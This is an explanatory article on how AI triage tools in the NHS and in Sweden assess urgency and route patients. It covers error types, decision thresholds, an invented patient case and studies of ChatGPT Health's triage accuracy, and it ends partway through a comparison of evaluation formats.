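# AI triage and routing of patients: how tools choose a service, and how overrides and errors are recorded and reviewed

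## What patient triage is, and how much of it software now does

Patient triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Health services do it at first contact, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis. Nurses, receptionists and telephone call handlers have long done this work, but software now does a growing part of it. A patient answers questions on a phone or a website, and a program estimates the urgency and, in some services, chooses which service the patient should use. In July 2026 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, announced that every user of its NHS App would have access to an AI triage tool by April 2028.

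Services sort patients because they cannot see everyone at once, and the order in which people ask for help is a poor guide to who needs it soonest. They also want to direct people away from services that are wrong for their problem. Clow and Hope write in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that 40% of people who go to a general practitioner (GP) or an accident and emergency department (A&E) could have been treated effectively by another service. They give no source for the figure and are arguing for the app, so it is better evidence of why services want to redirect patients than of how many could be treated elsewhere.

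Triage at first contact has more to do with working out what a patient is asking for and who should deal with it than with diagnosis, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an independent evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. It requires a judgement about timing (now, today, this week, or no appointment at all) and another about the service. The result, an urgency level and usually a service, is called the disposition. Routing turns the disposition into an actual destination, such as a booked GP slot. A few symptoms, such as crushing chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the face, are red flags, which should always lead to urgent or emergency care, whatever else the patient reports.

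NHS 111, the telephone line for people who need medical help but are not sure where to get it, illustrates where triage usually sends patients. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports 17.6 million final dispositions, or recommended next steps, in the year to March 2026. Of these, 43% were for primary care (GP practices and similar services outside hospital), 12% for an ambulance, 9% for self-care, 7% for a major emergency department and 6% for a dentist. In about a fifth of cases the caller also got an appointment, most often at a GP practice or GP hub, and about 280,000 callers got a timed slot at a major emergency department.

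### Triage without AI

At a GP practice, a receptionist usually does the first triage. When a patient rings or walks in, the receptionist asks what the problem is and, following the practice's rules, books an appointment, passes the request to a GP or suggests a pharmacist. Online requests go to an inbox, where a receptionist or doctor later handles them in much the same way. Shaw and colleagues describe how many practices adopted "total triage" during the pandemic, first handling every request remotely, and how most now use a mixture of online, telephone and face-to-face contact. They also stress that the decision is rarely made at one moment or in one place. Several staff members and pieces of software contribute to it, which makes it harder to establish afterwards who decided what.

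In an emergency department, a nurse assesses the patient in person and assigns an urgency level. Many departments use the Manchester scale, which has five levels from immediate to non-urgent.

Telephone triage is more tightly scripted. An NHS 111 call handler asks questions from a computer system, NHS Pathways, in which each answer determines the next question. The same answers always produce the same disposition. The questions also establish whether the caller needs to speak to a clinician. According to NHS England, a clinician or clinical adviser assessed 45% of triaged calls in 2025/26. In the rest, the caller got a disposition without a clinician taking part. Triage without clinicians predates AI. Newer tools add machine learning, often on top of fixed clinical rules, and some also use information from the patient's medical record or about how busy local services are.

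### Two kinds of error

Under-triage is a disposition less urgent than the patient needed, and over-triage is one more urgent. The table shows both for a hypothetical tool that handles 1,000 requests, 50 of them from patients who needed urgent care.

| | Needed urgent care (50) | Did not need it (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool's result: urgent** | 45, correct | 190, over-triage |
| **Tool's result: not urgent** | 5, under-triage | 760, correct |

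Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care whom the tool marks as urgent, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly marks as not urgent, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Even with these fairly high rates, only 45 of the 235 patients marked urgent, about one in five, needed urgent care. Urgent cases are rare at first contact, so even a modest error rate among the many patients who don't need urgent care can produce more false alarms than correct urgent results.

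Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the table is right 80.5% of the time, while a tool that marked nobody as urgent would be right 95% of the time but miss all 50 patients who needed help quickly.

A designer can usually make a triage tool more sensitive but less specific by lowering the threshold for "urgent". Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111 may deliberately favour sensitivity, sending people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited. This creates extra work for ambulance crews and emergency departments, and longer waits for the patients already there.

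The table leaves out misrouting, which means sending a patient to the wrong service, whether or not harm follows. This can happen even when the urgency is judged correctly. For example, a patient with a dental abscess might get a same-day appointment with a GP, who cannot do the dental work. The table also depends on knowing what each patient really needed, which is itself a judgement, and clinicians do not always agree on it.

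### Four degrees of automation

Products labelled "triage" differ widely in how much of the decision-making the software does. At the lower end, the tool only collects information. NHS England's *Expanding online consultations in the NHS App* described Accurx Patient Triage as this kind of tool in 2022. Patients filled in a form about a medical problem, a test result or a sick note and could attach a photograph. Practice staff sorted the queries and could save them to the patient's record. NHS England's *NHS App integrated live partners and services* still lists the product as a way to put medical and administrative queries to a GP.

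At the next level, the tool suggests a disposition to staff. Visiba Triage takes a history of new symptoms and gives health professionals an urgency rating based on the Manchester scale and a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities, according to its entry in the Digital Marketplace, a government catalogue for public buyers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are also being tested at this level. TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026) reports a completed pilot of one that the software company OneAdvanced trained on pseudonymised requests from NHS patients.

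At the next level of automation, the tool picks the route and a member of staff checks it before it takes effect. The NHS App tool fits best here, since Clow and Hope promise that the app's triage "will include clinical review". Other official wording leaves some doubt about whether a clinician checks every result.

The most automated tools route patients and book appointments with no check by staff, which is called autonomous routing. Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, works this way. A patient describes their symptoms, the software immediately decides what kind of appointment is right, and the patient books it in the NHS App at any hour, choosing from an average of 61 slots. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that the arrangement covers more than a million patients. It also reports that waits for an appointment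 fell from 11 days to three and that phone calls at peak hours fell by 47%. The Accelerator promotes new health products, including Rapid Health's, and this account is promotional. Its figures on waits and calls measure access, and it does not report how many patients were sent to the wrong place.

Smart Triage contradicts Shaw and colleagues' statement that in AI-enabled triage "final decisions remain subject to human review", at least where the decision is which appointment a patient gets. Their more cautious claim, that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS, holds up, since a million patients is a small part of England's population.

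The same product can also automate triage to different degrees. Visiba advertises "configurable levels of automation" in its catalogue entry, so a buyer who wants to know how much the software decides has to ask how a particular practice has set it up.

Almost all GP practices in England can now collect patient requests online. The government press release *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients* puts the share of practices with online access at 98.7% and reports a record 8 million online requests in October 2025. Most of those requests probably went to a member of staff, because a staffed inbox is still the usual arrangement. However, many suppliers sell software that does more than collect requests. A survey of primary care in the South East by NHS England (2025) drew on one company's list of 54 AI tools from 46 suppliers, for triage and other purposes.

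### The NHS App tool

NHS England's own tool is called My NHS GP, according to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* in Pulse, a trade magazine for GPs. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* describes how it works. The patient opens the NHS App and answers questions about the problem. The tool adapts later questions to earlier answers and may ask for more detail or for photographs. It then produces a summary for a clinician. After the clinician reviews it, the patient hears by phone or text message what happens next. Patients may be directed to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care advice, and they can still contact their practice in the old ways, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*.

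The first trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England called it a success, citing a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone. Pulse pointed out at the time that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice's workload fell.

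NHS England named no company in its announcement, so it is not certain who supplies the triage engine. The best lead is a University of Oxford research project with Wealden Ridge that combines Visiba Triage with the Johns Hopkins Adjusted Clinical Groups system, software that gauges how complex a patient's medical needs are. The university calls the combination Intelligent Navigation and describes it as a text-based tool that patients reach from the NHS App and that aims to rank them by medical history as well as symptoms. The practice and the design both match, so Visiba is the likely supplier, but this is an inference. IBM holds a £160.1 million contract to develop the app as a whole from May 2026 to March 2028, according to Digital Health's *IBM awarded £160m to transform NHS App into ‘health companion’*. IBM lists "smart triage (intelligent navigation)" among the app's next features,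 but there is no evidence that it makes the engine.

The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients, all in London according to HTN, within 12 months of the July 2026 announcement, and every user of the app by April 2028. IBM gives the app 14 million monthly active users, so the London phase would cover a number equal to about 1.4% of them, leaving roughly nine months to extend the tool to everyone else. NHS England's *NHS App Roadmap*, last edited on 22 July 2026, describes the team as "trialling AI-assisted triage across London" and "exploring ways to scale" it to the rest of England. That appears to be the latest official update on progress as of early October 2026, and it falls short of a rollout plan. The Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027, in time to inform the expansion beyond London if NHS England waits for it.

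In a survey by the Health Foundation, a think tank, only 49% of respondents said they would be willing to use My NHS GP.

### Who has a hand in it

The patient supplies the symptoms and can ignore the advice. The practice receives the request, and its staff can send the patient somewhere the tool didn't propose. Either decision is an override. The supplier builds the software and changes it over time. The commissioner pays for it, and may be NHS England, a regional NHS board or the practice itself; Shaw and colleagues expect tension over which level should choose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. When something goes badly wrong, a safety investigator may look into the causes without assigning blame. In England, this has been the job of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body.

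Most of these parties are not involved when somebody types the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT. The chatbot may advise calling an ambulance or resting in bed for a day, and it can under-triage or over-triage like any other tool. But it is outside the health service, so it cannot book the GP appointment it recommends or hand the patient over to a nurse. Because no practice receives the request, no member of staff can correct the advice. If the patient does something else, the health service has no record of the advice.

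## How a description of symptoms becomes a destination

A triage tool takes in a patient's description of symptoms, screens for red flags, asks follow-up questions, estimates the urgency, finds a service, tells the patient where to go and hands the case to staff. Products merge or reorder some of these steps. A mistake at any one step can send the patient to the wrong place.

Alan is an invented patient whose case illustrates the whole process. He is 58 and has had what he calls indigestion since last night. It is actually pressure behind the breastbone that came on when he climbed the stairs, caused by a narrowed artery in his heart. He needs emergency care. He also has type 2 diabetes and spent a night in hospital with chest pain three years ago, but he doesn't think to mention either.

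### The description and the questions

Alan starts by typing his own words, ticking boxes on a form, or both. Sweden's 1177 direkt, an online symptom checker and chat service for primary care, accepts both. It is used in 11 of Sweden's 21 regions, according to *Factors affecting nurses’ acceptance of a digital triage platform* (Hermansson-Borrebaeck, Milos-Nymberg and colleagues, 2026). Only the fixed answers patients choose count towards the urgency level. Inera, the company that provides the service nationally, explains in its troubleshooting guide, *Manual för felsökning och återkoppling* (2023), that free-text answers appear in the summary for staff with an asterisk to show that the triage calculation left them out. If Alan wrote "tight feeling on the stairs" in a text box and ticked nothing about his chest, a nurse might notice the sentence later, but his urgency level would not change.

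Software that interprets free text can avoid this. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, give the example of a program that treats "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina, which is pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. This helps patients who don't know the medical term, but Alan has used a medical-sounding term that is wrong. A tool that takes "indigestion" literally will ask about meals and heartburn, unless its designers have also linked the word to the heart.

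Some services keep certain patients out of the online route. On its *Check your symptoms* page, NHS 111 tells people to phone instead if they have several long-term conditions or complex care needs, need end-of-life care, or are seeking help for a child under five. Alan has one long-term condition, which he rarely thinks about, so he continues online.

The red-flag screen comes next. NHS Pathways, the question system behind NHS 111, starts with life-threatening symptoms, which trigger an ambulance, and works down to less urgent ones, as NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* explains. The patient's answers lead either to an emergency disposition or to more questions. The screen fails when patients don't recognise their own symptom in the question. Alan doesn't think of his discomfort as chest pain, so he answers no, and the triage continues with his most important symptom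 recorded as absent.

The follow-up questions depend on the patient's earlier answers. In 1177 direkt, they come from Rådgivningsstödet (RGS), the national guidelines that Swedish nurses use to triage by phone. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) describes RGS as more than 180 protocols, each for one symptom, written for professionals to interpret. Turning them into a questionnaire for patients creates a very large number of possible paths, some of which have gaps. Ilicki and colleagues, some of whom work for the checker's maker, Platform24, tested the checker on past triage errors. They traced some wrong results to questions that never appeared because the condition for showing them was missing.

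A single answer can also change the result a great deal. In one test case, a woman had pain and swelling in her arm after surgery and, according to RGS, needed an assessment within a few hours. A tester playing her reported sudden weakness in the arm, which was not in the case description, and the urgency rose to immediate.

When a symptom has been missed, Inera asks staff to check whether the patient saw the relevant answer and didn't choose it, or never saw it. If the answer never appeared, the fault is in the questionnaire and Platform24 can correct it. If the patient saw it but didn't choose it, Inera warns that staff cannot reliably work out why later. Its example is a patient who said in the questionnaire that they had no trouble swallowing, then told staff in the chat that they did.

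Patients also notice the weakness of these questions. Eriksson and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 23 users of 1177 direkt for *Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*. The users found the symptom checker either too broad or too narrow. It often could not interpret what they entered and left them to draw their own conclusions.

By the end of the questions, Alan has reported discomfort in his upper abdomen since last night that gets worse when he is active. He has reported no fever, vomiting or chest pain.

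### Four kinds of engine

The engine is the part of the software that turns these answers into an urgency level. There are four main kinds, and a product may combine several. For example, a tool might use a language model to read the free text, fixed rules for red flags and a statistical model for everything else.

NHS Pathways and 1177 direkt use fixed rules written by clinicians, so the same answers always give the same result. RGS has five urgency levels: immediately, within a few hours, within 24 hours, at the next free slot in office hours, or no assessment for now, often with self-care advice. A rule might put a patient like Alan, who has indigestion and no alarm symptoms, in the fourth level.

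Staff can fully trace a result like this to the rule that applied, but tracing it doesn't show whether the rule was a good one. In 1177 direkt, they can open the original answers, see every question and option the patient saw, and compare the outcome with RGS.

People update a rule engine through deliberate edits. Clinicians write the changes to NHS Pathways, which go out as numbered releases or similar packages, and users must complete the training for a release before they use it. Under Inera's *Rutin för synpunkter på medicinskt innehåll* (2024), staff in Sweden can send in a form if they disagree with a question or the priority it produces. An edit affects only patients whose answers reach the edited rule, but it can have side effects because a changed question may lead those patients to different questions later.

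**Probabilistic models** weigh the conditions that could explain the symptoms. One example is Red Robin, the engine in Visiba Triage. According to Visiba's *Red Robin drivs av AI*, it picks out symptoms from the patient's free text, asks about related symptoms and risk factors, and then calculates the probability of different diagnoses.

The basic calculation is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new information arrives. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 in 1,000 men of Alan's age who report indigestion are having a heart emergency, so the odds are 2 to 998. Suppose also that discomfort on exertion is three times as common among those men as among the rest. Alan's report of discomfort on exertion then multiplies the odds by three, to 6 to 998, or a probability of about 0.6%. A real model has to consider many conditions at once. It also can't simply multiply the odds once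 for each symptom when two symptoms tend to occur together, because it would count much of the same evidence twice.

A clinician who opens Alan's case in Visiba Triage sees a list of possible diagnoses. If the list includes heart conditions, it gives a better idea of the basis for the engine's result than an urgency level alone. Visiba's medical team updates the engine with feedback from real cases, and after a visit, clinicians can enter the diagnosis they made. An update can change results even if the questions stay the same. For example, raising the starting figure from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 would roughly double the estimated risk for every man in Alan's position.

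**Classifiers trained on past triage decisions.** Developers give the software thousands of old requests with the urgency staff assigned to each, and it learns which words and answers go with which urgency. Patchs, an online consultation service used by GP practices in England, includes this kind of classifier. The weakness of this method is that past decisions show what staff did, which isn't always what patients needed. If receptionists usually gave men with indigestion a routine appointment, a classifier trained on their decisions will tend to do the same with Alan.

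A classifier can usually show which words or answers raised or lowered a score. But these are associations in old data, and a clinician may find them hard to interpret. Alamoudi and colleagues want triage tools to show a short list of the main reasons for escalating a case and some indication of uncertainty. They also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical requests get the same reasons. Retraining can change many results at once, including those of patients quite unlike the cases that prompted it. They therefore call for version control, audit logs and regular revalidation.

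**Large language models.** A language model can read Alan's whole message, connect the stairs with the tightness and write a follow-up question that no designer prepared. Of the four kinds of engine, it handles unexpected wording best and is the hardest to check. It can give a fluent reason for its result, but the model generates that reason too, and it may not describe what led to the result. The same message can get different answers on different occasions, depending on how the developer has set up the model. An update, whether a new model or a few changed lines of instructions, can alter results for any patient, and the practice may see no difference on the screen.

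### How likely an emergency has to be

Before the tool can use Alan's estimated risk of 0.6% to choose a service, someone has to decide how likely an emergency must be for the tool to send a patient to emergency care. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to miss an emergency or to send someone to emergency care unnecessarily.

The probability of an emergency is p. C_over is the combined harm, inconvenience and expense of sending someone to emergency care who didn't need it, and C_under is the same total for sending someone with an emergency elsewhere. Correct decisions add nothing to either total.

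If the tool sends the patient to emergency care, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. If it sends the patient elsewhere, the expected cost is p × C_under. Emergency care is the better choice when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed emergency counts as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the threshold for sending a patient to emergency care is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Among patients at exactly that probability, the tool would send 99 unnecessarily for every real emergency. Alan's probability of having an emergency is 0.6%, so the tool would not send him. If a missed emergency counted as 199 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.5% and the tool would send him.

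The effect on a whole service can be large. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 200 have a 10% risk of an emergency, 800 have a 2% risk, 2,000 have Alan's 0.6%, and 7,000 have 0.1%. On average, 55 of them would have an emergency. The table shows where they would go at three thresholds.

| Cost of a missed emergency (unnecessary trip = 1) | Threshold | Patients sent to emergency care | Emergencies among them | Emergencies sent elsewhere |
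|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 200 | 20 | 35 |
| 99 | 1% | 1,000 | 36 | 19 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 3,000 | 48 | 7 |

With the same patients and engine, moving the threshold from 1% to 0.5% triples the number sent to emergency care and finds 12 more emergencies. The same reasoning applies to less urgent decisions, such as the choice between a GP appointment today and self-care. At each boundary, a lower threshold means more patients are sent to care they don't need, and a higher one means more patients who need that care are missed.

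The formula depends on accurate probabilities. Among patients to whom the engine assigns a 1% chance of an emergency, about one in 100 must have one. The formula also uses a fixed value for the burden of an unnecessary trip. That burden grows when the emergency department is full, so a threshold that makes sense on a quiet morning may do harm on a busy January night.

Few services publish how they weigh different routing errors, and a rule engine need not contain numbers for this, but its rules still reflect such a judgement. Under RGS, a child who is unusually thirsty or urinates a lot, which can be a sign of diabetes, needs an assessment within a few hours. Ilicki and colleagues report that the designers of the Swedish checker deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours if the answers rule out confusion, headache, vomiting, tiredness, weight loss, stomach pain and breath that smells of acetone.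 The designers therefore judged the remaining risk small enough to accept.

The American College of Surgeons has suggested that an under-triage rate of 5% and an over-triage rate of 25% to 35% are acceptable for trauma patients, according to Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. They argue that remote tools should lean towards caution because nobody can examine the patient or notice how they look and sound. Their affiliations include two companies that make digital triage tools, Your.MD and eConsult, though the argument doesn't make those companies' products look better. They also warn that over-triage can harm patients directly through unnecessary tests and treatment.

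### Urgency and service are separate decisions

Suppose the tool directs Alan to speak to a primary care service within six hours. That is too slow for his condition, but even a correct urgency level would not determine which service he should contact.

In NHS Pathways, a disposition specifies the skills a patient needs and how soon. The software then uses the patient's location and a few codes to search for a match in the Directory of Services, a database of NHS services in England. There are hundreds of disposition codes. NHS Digital's *Key Concepts*, the directory's technical documentation, gives "Dx13" as the code for speaking to a primary care service within six hours and "Dx17" for contacting a dental service within one hour.

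Another pair of codes describes the problem and the clinical need. One pairing for a blunt ankle or foot injury indicates a need for a full assessment in primary care, while another, for a patient who can't put weight on the foot, indicates a need for an emergency department. The problem is the same in both, so a wrong code for the need alone can produce a list of unsuitable services.

According to NHS Digital's *Directory of Services (DoS)*, the directory ranks results by how close each service is, when it is open and what it offers. Alan's own practice is closed at seven on a Friday evening, so his top results might be an out-of-hours GP service and an urgent treatment centre.

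A good match depends on accurate directory entries. Regional NHS teams maintain the directory, and community pharmacies are the only services that can update their own information in it. If an urgent treatment centre starts closing at eight instead of ten, the directory will be wrong until the regional team hears of the change and enters it. Until then, patients whose urgency was assessed correctly may still be sent to the centre after it has closed.

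An open service can also be unsuitable for the patient. A pharmacy 200 metres from Alan's house can sell him an antacid, but it cannot run the blood tests that help rule out a heart attack. A directory entry therefore has to show what a service can treat as well as where it is. NHS Digital allows both broad entries, such as "high street pharmacy", and narrower ones, such as that pharmacy's flu vaccination service. Broader entries are less helpful for excluding services that can't deal with the patient's problem.

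Capacity is harder to keep up to date than opening hours because it changes by the hour. A service listed as open may still be unable to see Alan within six hours. A booking reserves a particular slot, but without one the patient may have to phone several services or turn up and wait. NHS Digital is developing a common standard for bookings and referrals between NHS computer systems, and some systems already use the directory to book directly from 111 and 999.

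Sweden's system offers fewer destinations, so it has less matching to do. The patient gets self-care advice, a digital assessment by a nurse, or a recommendation to go to an emergency department. The nurse usually works at the patient's own health centre, and local rules determine what staff can handle online. *1177 direkt* (Pätsi and Lantz Persson, 2024) lists sore throats, coughs and rashes among the problems suitable for digital care in the Örebro region. There, children under 15 with a urinary infection need an in-person visit, and staff refer sick babies under six months to a children's clinic.

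Some cases still go by mistake to a health centre where the patient isn't registered. The Örebro guideline makes the centre that receives the case responsible for passing it on. Outside the chat's opening hours, patients with urgent problems answer all the questions but aren't directed to a clinic. The service tells them to phone 1177, the national health line, to find out which clinic to contact.

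### Telling the patient and handing over to staff

The patient now gets a message, which should give the urgency, the service and what to do if symptoms get worse. Even a correct message can fail if the patient misreads it or decides not to follow it. In the research that Ilicki and colleagues cite, compliance with RGS advice has ranged from 55% to 100%, depending on the setting and the urgency.

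Alan may take a message to speak to a GP this evening as confirmation that he has indigestion. A warning about when to call 999 could still save him, but only if it lists the right symptoms. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend that such warnings match the reasoning behind the triage result, which makes sense when that reasoning is right. But if the engine has attributed Alan's symptoms to a stomach problem, a matching warning might list black stools and vomiting blood and omit chest tightness and arm pain.

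Staff receive the case at about the same time. In 1177 direkt, it appears in the health centre's patient list with a priority from 1 to 5, as Inera's *Modul 1* describes, and staff work through the list in that order. If the priority is too low, staff see the case later and have their first chance to correct the error later. The delay can be long. Region Kronoberg accepts requests around the clock but answers them from 8:00 to 16:30 on working days. A request sent at 19:00 on a Friday would wait 61 hours for a reply, unless the automatic assessment had already sent the patient elsewhere.

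The nurse sees a summary that the software generates from the patient's answers. The summary can mislead if it blurs the difference between a symptom the patient denied and an answer the patient didn't choose, and Inera's manual treats these separately. In Inera's *Chatt exempel*, a set of model conversations for staff, the nurse begins by reading the main answers back and asking whether they are correct. The patient in the example has earache, a fever and a headache, and the nurse also checks that she has no stiff neck. A conversation like this could help Alan, because a nurse who asked him to point to the discomfort would probably send for an ambulance.

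Hermansson-Borrebaeck and colleagues surveyed 164 nurses in southern Sweden and found that 43% rated the transfer of information from patients negatively, while 14% rated it positively. The rest were neutral or gave incomplete answers. Managers forwarded the survey to the nurses, so those who replied may not be typical. The ratings also measure how useful nurses found the information, not how often it was wrong.

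It is less clear when staff would see a case like Alan's in the NHS App. Read literally, NHS England's description means that the tool would send some patients straight to a suitable service and pass other patients' information to clinicians, who would then set priorities. Clow and Hope's promise of clinical review suggests otherwise. The difference is substantial for Alan because he looks like a low-risk patient, the kind a service would be most likely to route automatically.

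### Adding the medical record

None of the steps so far has used Alan's GP record, which shows his diabetes and his night in hospital with chest pain. Either would make a doctor question whether this was "indigestion". The University of Oxford describes this as a gap in current triage for same-day care, which relies almost entirely on the symptoms patients report at the time. Two people with the same symptoms may need very different responses because of their medical histories.

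Nguyen and colleagues also noted in 2022 that fully digital systems often have no access to medical histories and depend on whatever the patient enters. NHS 111 online works around this by advising patients with several long-term conditions to phone, but the advice helps only those who read it and realise it applies to them.

In Intelligent Navigation, an Oxford project with Visiba, patients describe their symptoms in a short text chat while the system assembles a summary that includes relevant parts of their electronic record and their Johns Hopkins complexity score. The summary goes to a doctor, paramedic, pharmacist or practice nurse. If a patient can't use the app, a trained receptionist goes through the system with them.

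Suppose Alan's history is three times as common among men with a heart emergency as among other men who report the same symptoms. His odds rise from 6 in 998 to 18 in 998, or about 1.8%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the tool would send him to emergency care, even though his answers are the same as before.

That calculation assumes that the record affects the urgency estimate. The university says the record appears in the summary for clinicians, but doesn't say whether it also changes the urgency that Visiba's engine calculates. If the record appears only in the summary, Alan's place in the queue may still reflect his symptoms alone, and his safety depends on how soon a clinician reads the summary.

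The complexity score is also of limited use for assessing a single complaint. It can show that a patient has a lot of illness overall, but a high score doesn't make indigestion more likely to be a heart problem in particular. Alan's diabetes and earlier chest pain are more useful than his score. The record may also be incomplete, for instance when someone has recently moved to the country or has rarely seen a doctor. An engine that treats an empty record as a sign of good health would underestimate the risk for these patients.

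The National Institute for Health and Care Research has given the project £709,630. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, leads the team, which is testing the system at Wealden Ridge, the practice that also hosted the first NHS App trial. The team will evaluate waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money, and will survey and interview patients and staff. Hannah Gibson, Visiba's lead on the project, says the work may eventually make it possible to automate some pathways safely for certain groups of patients. The university's announcement doesn't list the number of patients sent to the wrong place among the measures, although that would be the key figure for judging whether such automation is safe.

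The project runs from March 2026 to August 2027, so it will end about eight months before the NHS App tool is due to reach every user.

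## How often the tools send patients to the wrong place

There appears to be no published figure for how often AI triage sends NHS patients to the wrong service. The University of Manchester's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, the register entry for a study of Patchs, says that the NHS already uses AI for triage but "we don't know how accurate it is or if it treats all patients fairly".

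Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. Researchers enter each case into a tool and compare its recommendation with that answer. Ilicki and colleagues cite a review in which the average triage accuracy of online symptom checkers ranged from 27% to 92%. The studies used such different methods that this range is little help in choosing a tool.

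### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

The test that drew the most attention was of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February.

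The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results and vital signs. It tested each of these 60 vignettes with all 16 combinations of four details, producing 960 responses. The details were whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message included an "anchoring" remark (such as someone playing the symptoms down), and whether an obstacle such as lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach.

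For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three doctors had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and the table shows the results for those. In the other half, either of two neighbouring answers was acceptable.

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
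|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The bottom row is the source of the widely repeated claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies. The claim rests on four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). In 33 of 64 responses, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of those 33 responses, 28 were about asthma.

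In one version of the asthma case, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and has low blood oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health often mentioned these warning signs in its explanation, but then pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some responses to the ketoacidosis case, it named the condition correctly but didn't send the patient to hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it handles textbook emergencies well but fails when the danger is that the illness will get worse.

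They have some support for this. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across both sets, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. A referee wrote in the published peer review that the chatbot does better on emergencies overall than the main result suggests. The researchers chose the mix of emergencies, so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of what happens to real patients. The figure would have been higher with more asthma cases and lower with more strokes.

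The same referee pointed out that the 960 responses are not all separate tests. If changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affects the answer, the 16 versions of a case are close to repeats of the same test.

Blood results and vital signs made the chatbot more accurate overall, mainly because it sent fewer patients with minor problems to a doctor. But they made it less accurate for ketoacidosis. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but failed to do so in five of 16 when it also had the laboratory values, several of which looked reassuring. This matters for tools that add the medical record to triage, since extra information can also make an emergency look less serious.

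The suicide warnings were also erratic. ChatGPT Health is meant to direct people at high risk to a US crisis line. For a patient who had thought of a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when laboratory values were left out and in none of the 16 when they were included. The message appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 to those with active thoughts but no method, and two of 32 to the patient with only passive thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts don't fully support this, because the message appeared least often for the patient with only passive thoughts.

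When a relative or friend offered reassurance in vignettes with two acceptable answers, the share of the chatbot's responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Among patients who clearly needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The study shows that reassurance can change borderline decisions, but not that it makes the chatbot miss clear emergencies.

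### How much depends on the answer format

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse. According to a press report reposted by Word & Brown as *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the company designed the chatbot for follow-up questions and had released it to only a limited number of users. But Mount Sinai said in its announcement that the tool has about 40 million users a day.

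The format was restrictive because the researchers told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. In the peer review, they argue that the true error rate is probably higher than the one they measured, because real patients give messier and less complete descriptions. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer questions, which could lower the error rate.

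Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the original 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared four formats, using the original wording or a version rewritten in a patient's voice, and asking for a letter or a free-text answer. Two language models then converted the free text into letters. The results for the same four emergency vignettes were:

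| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, as in the original test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 21% |
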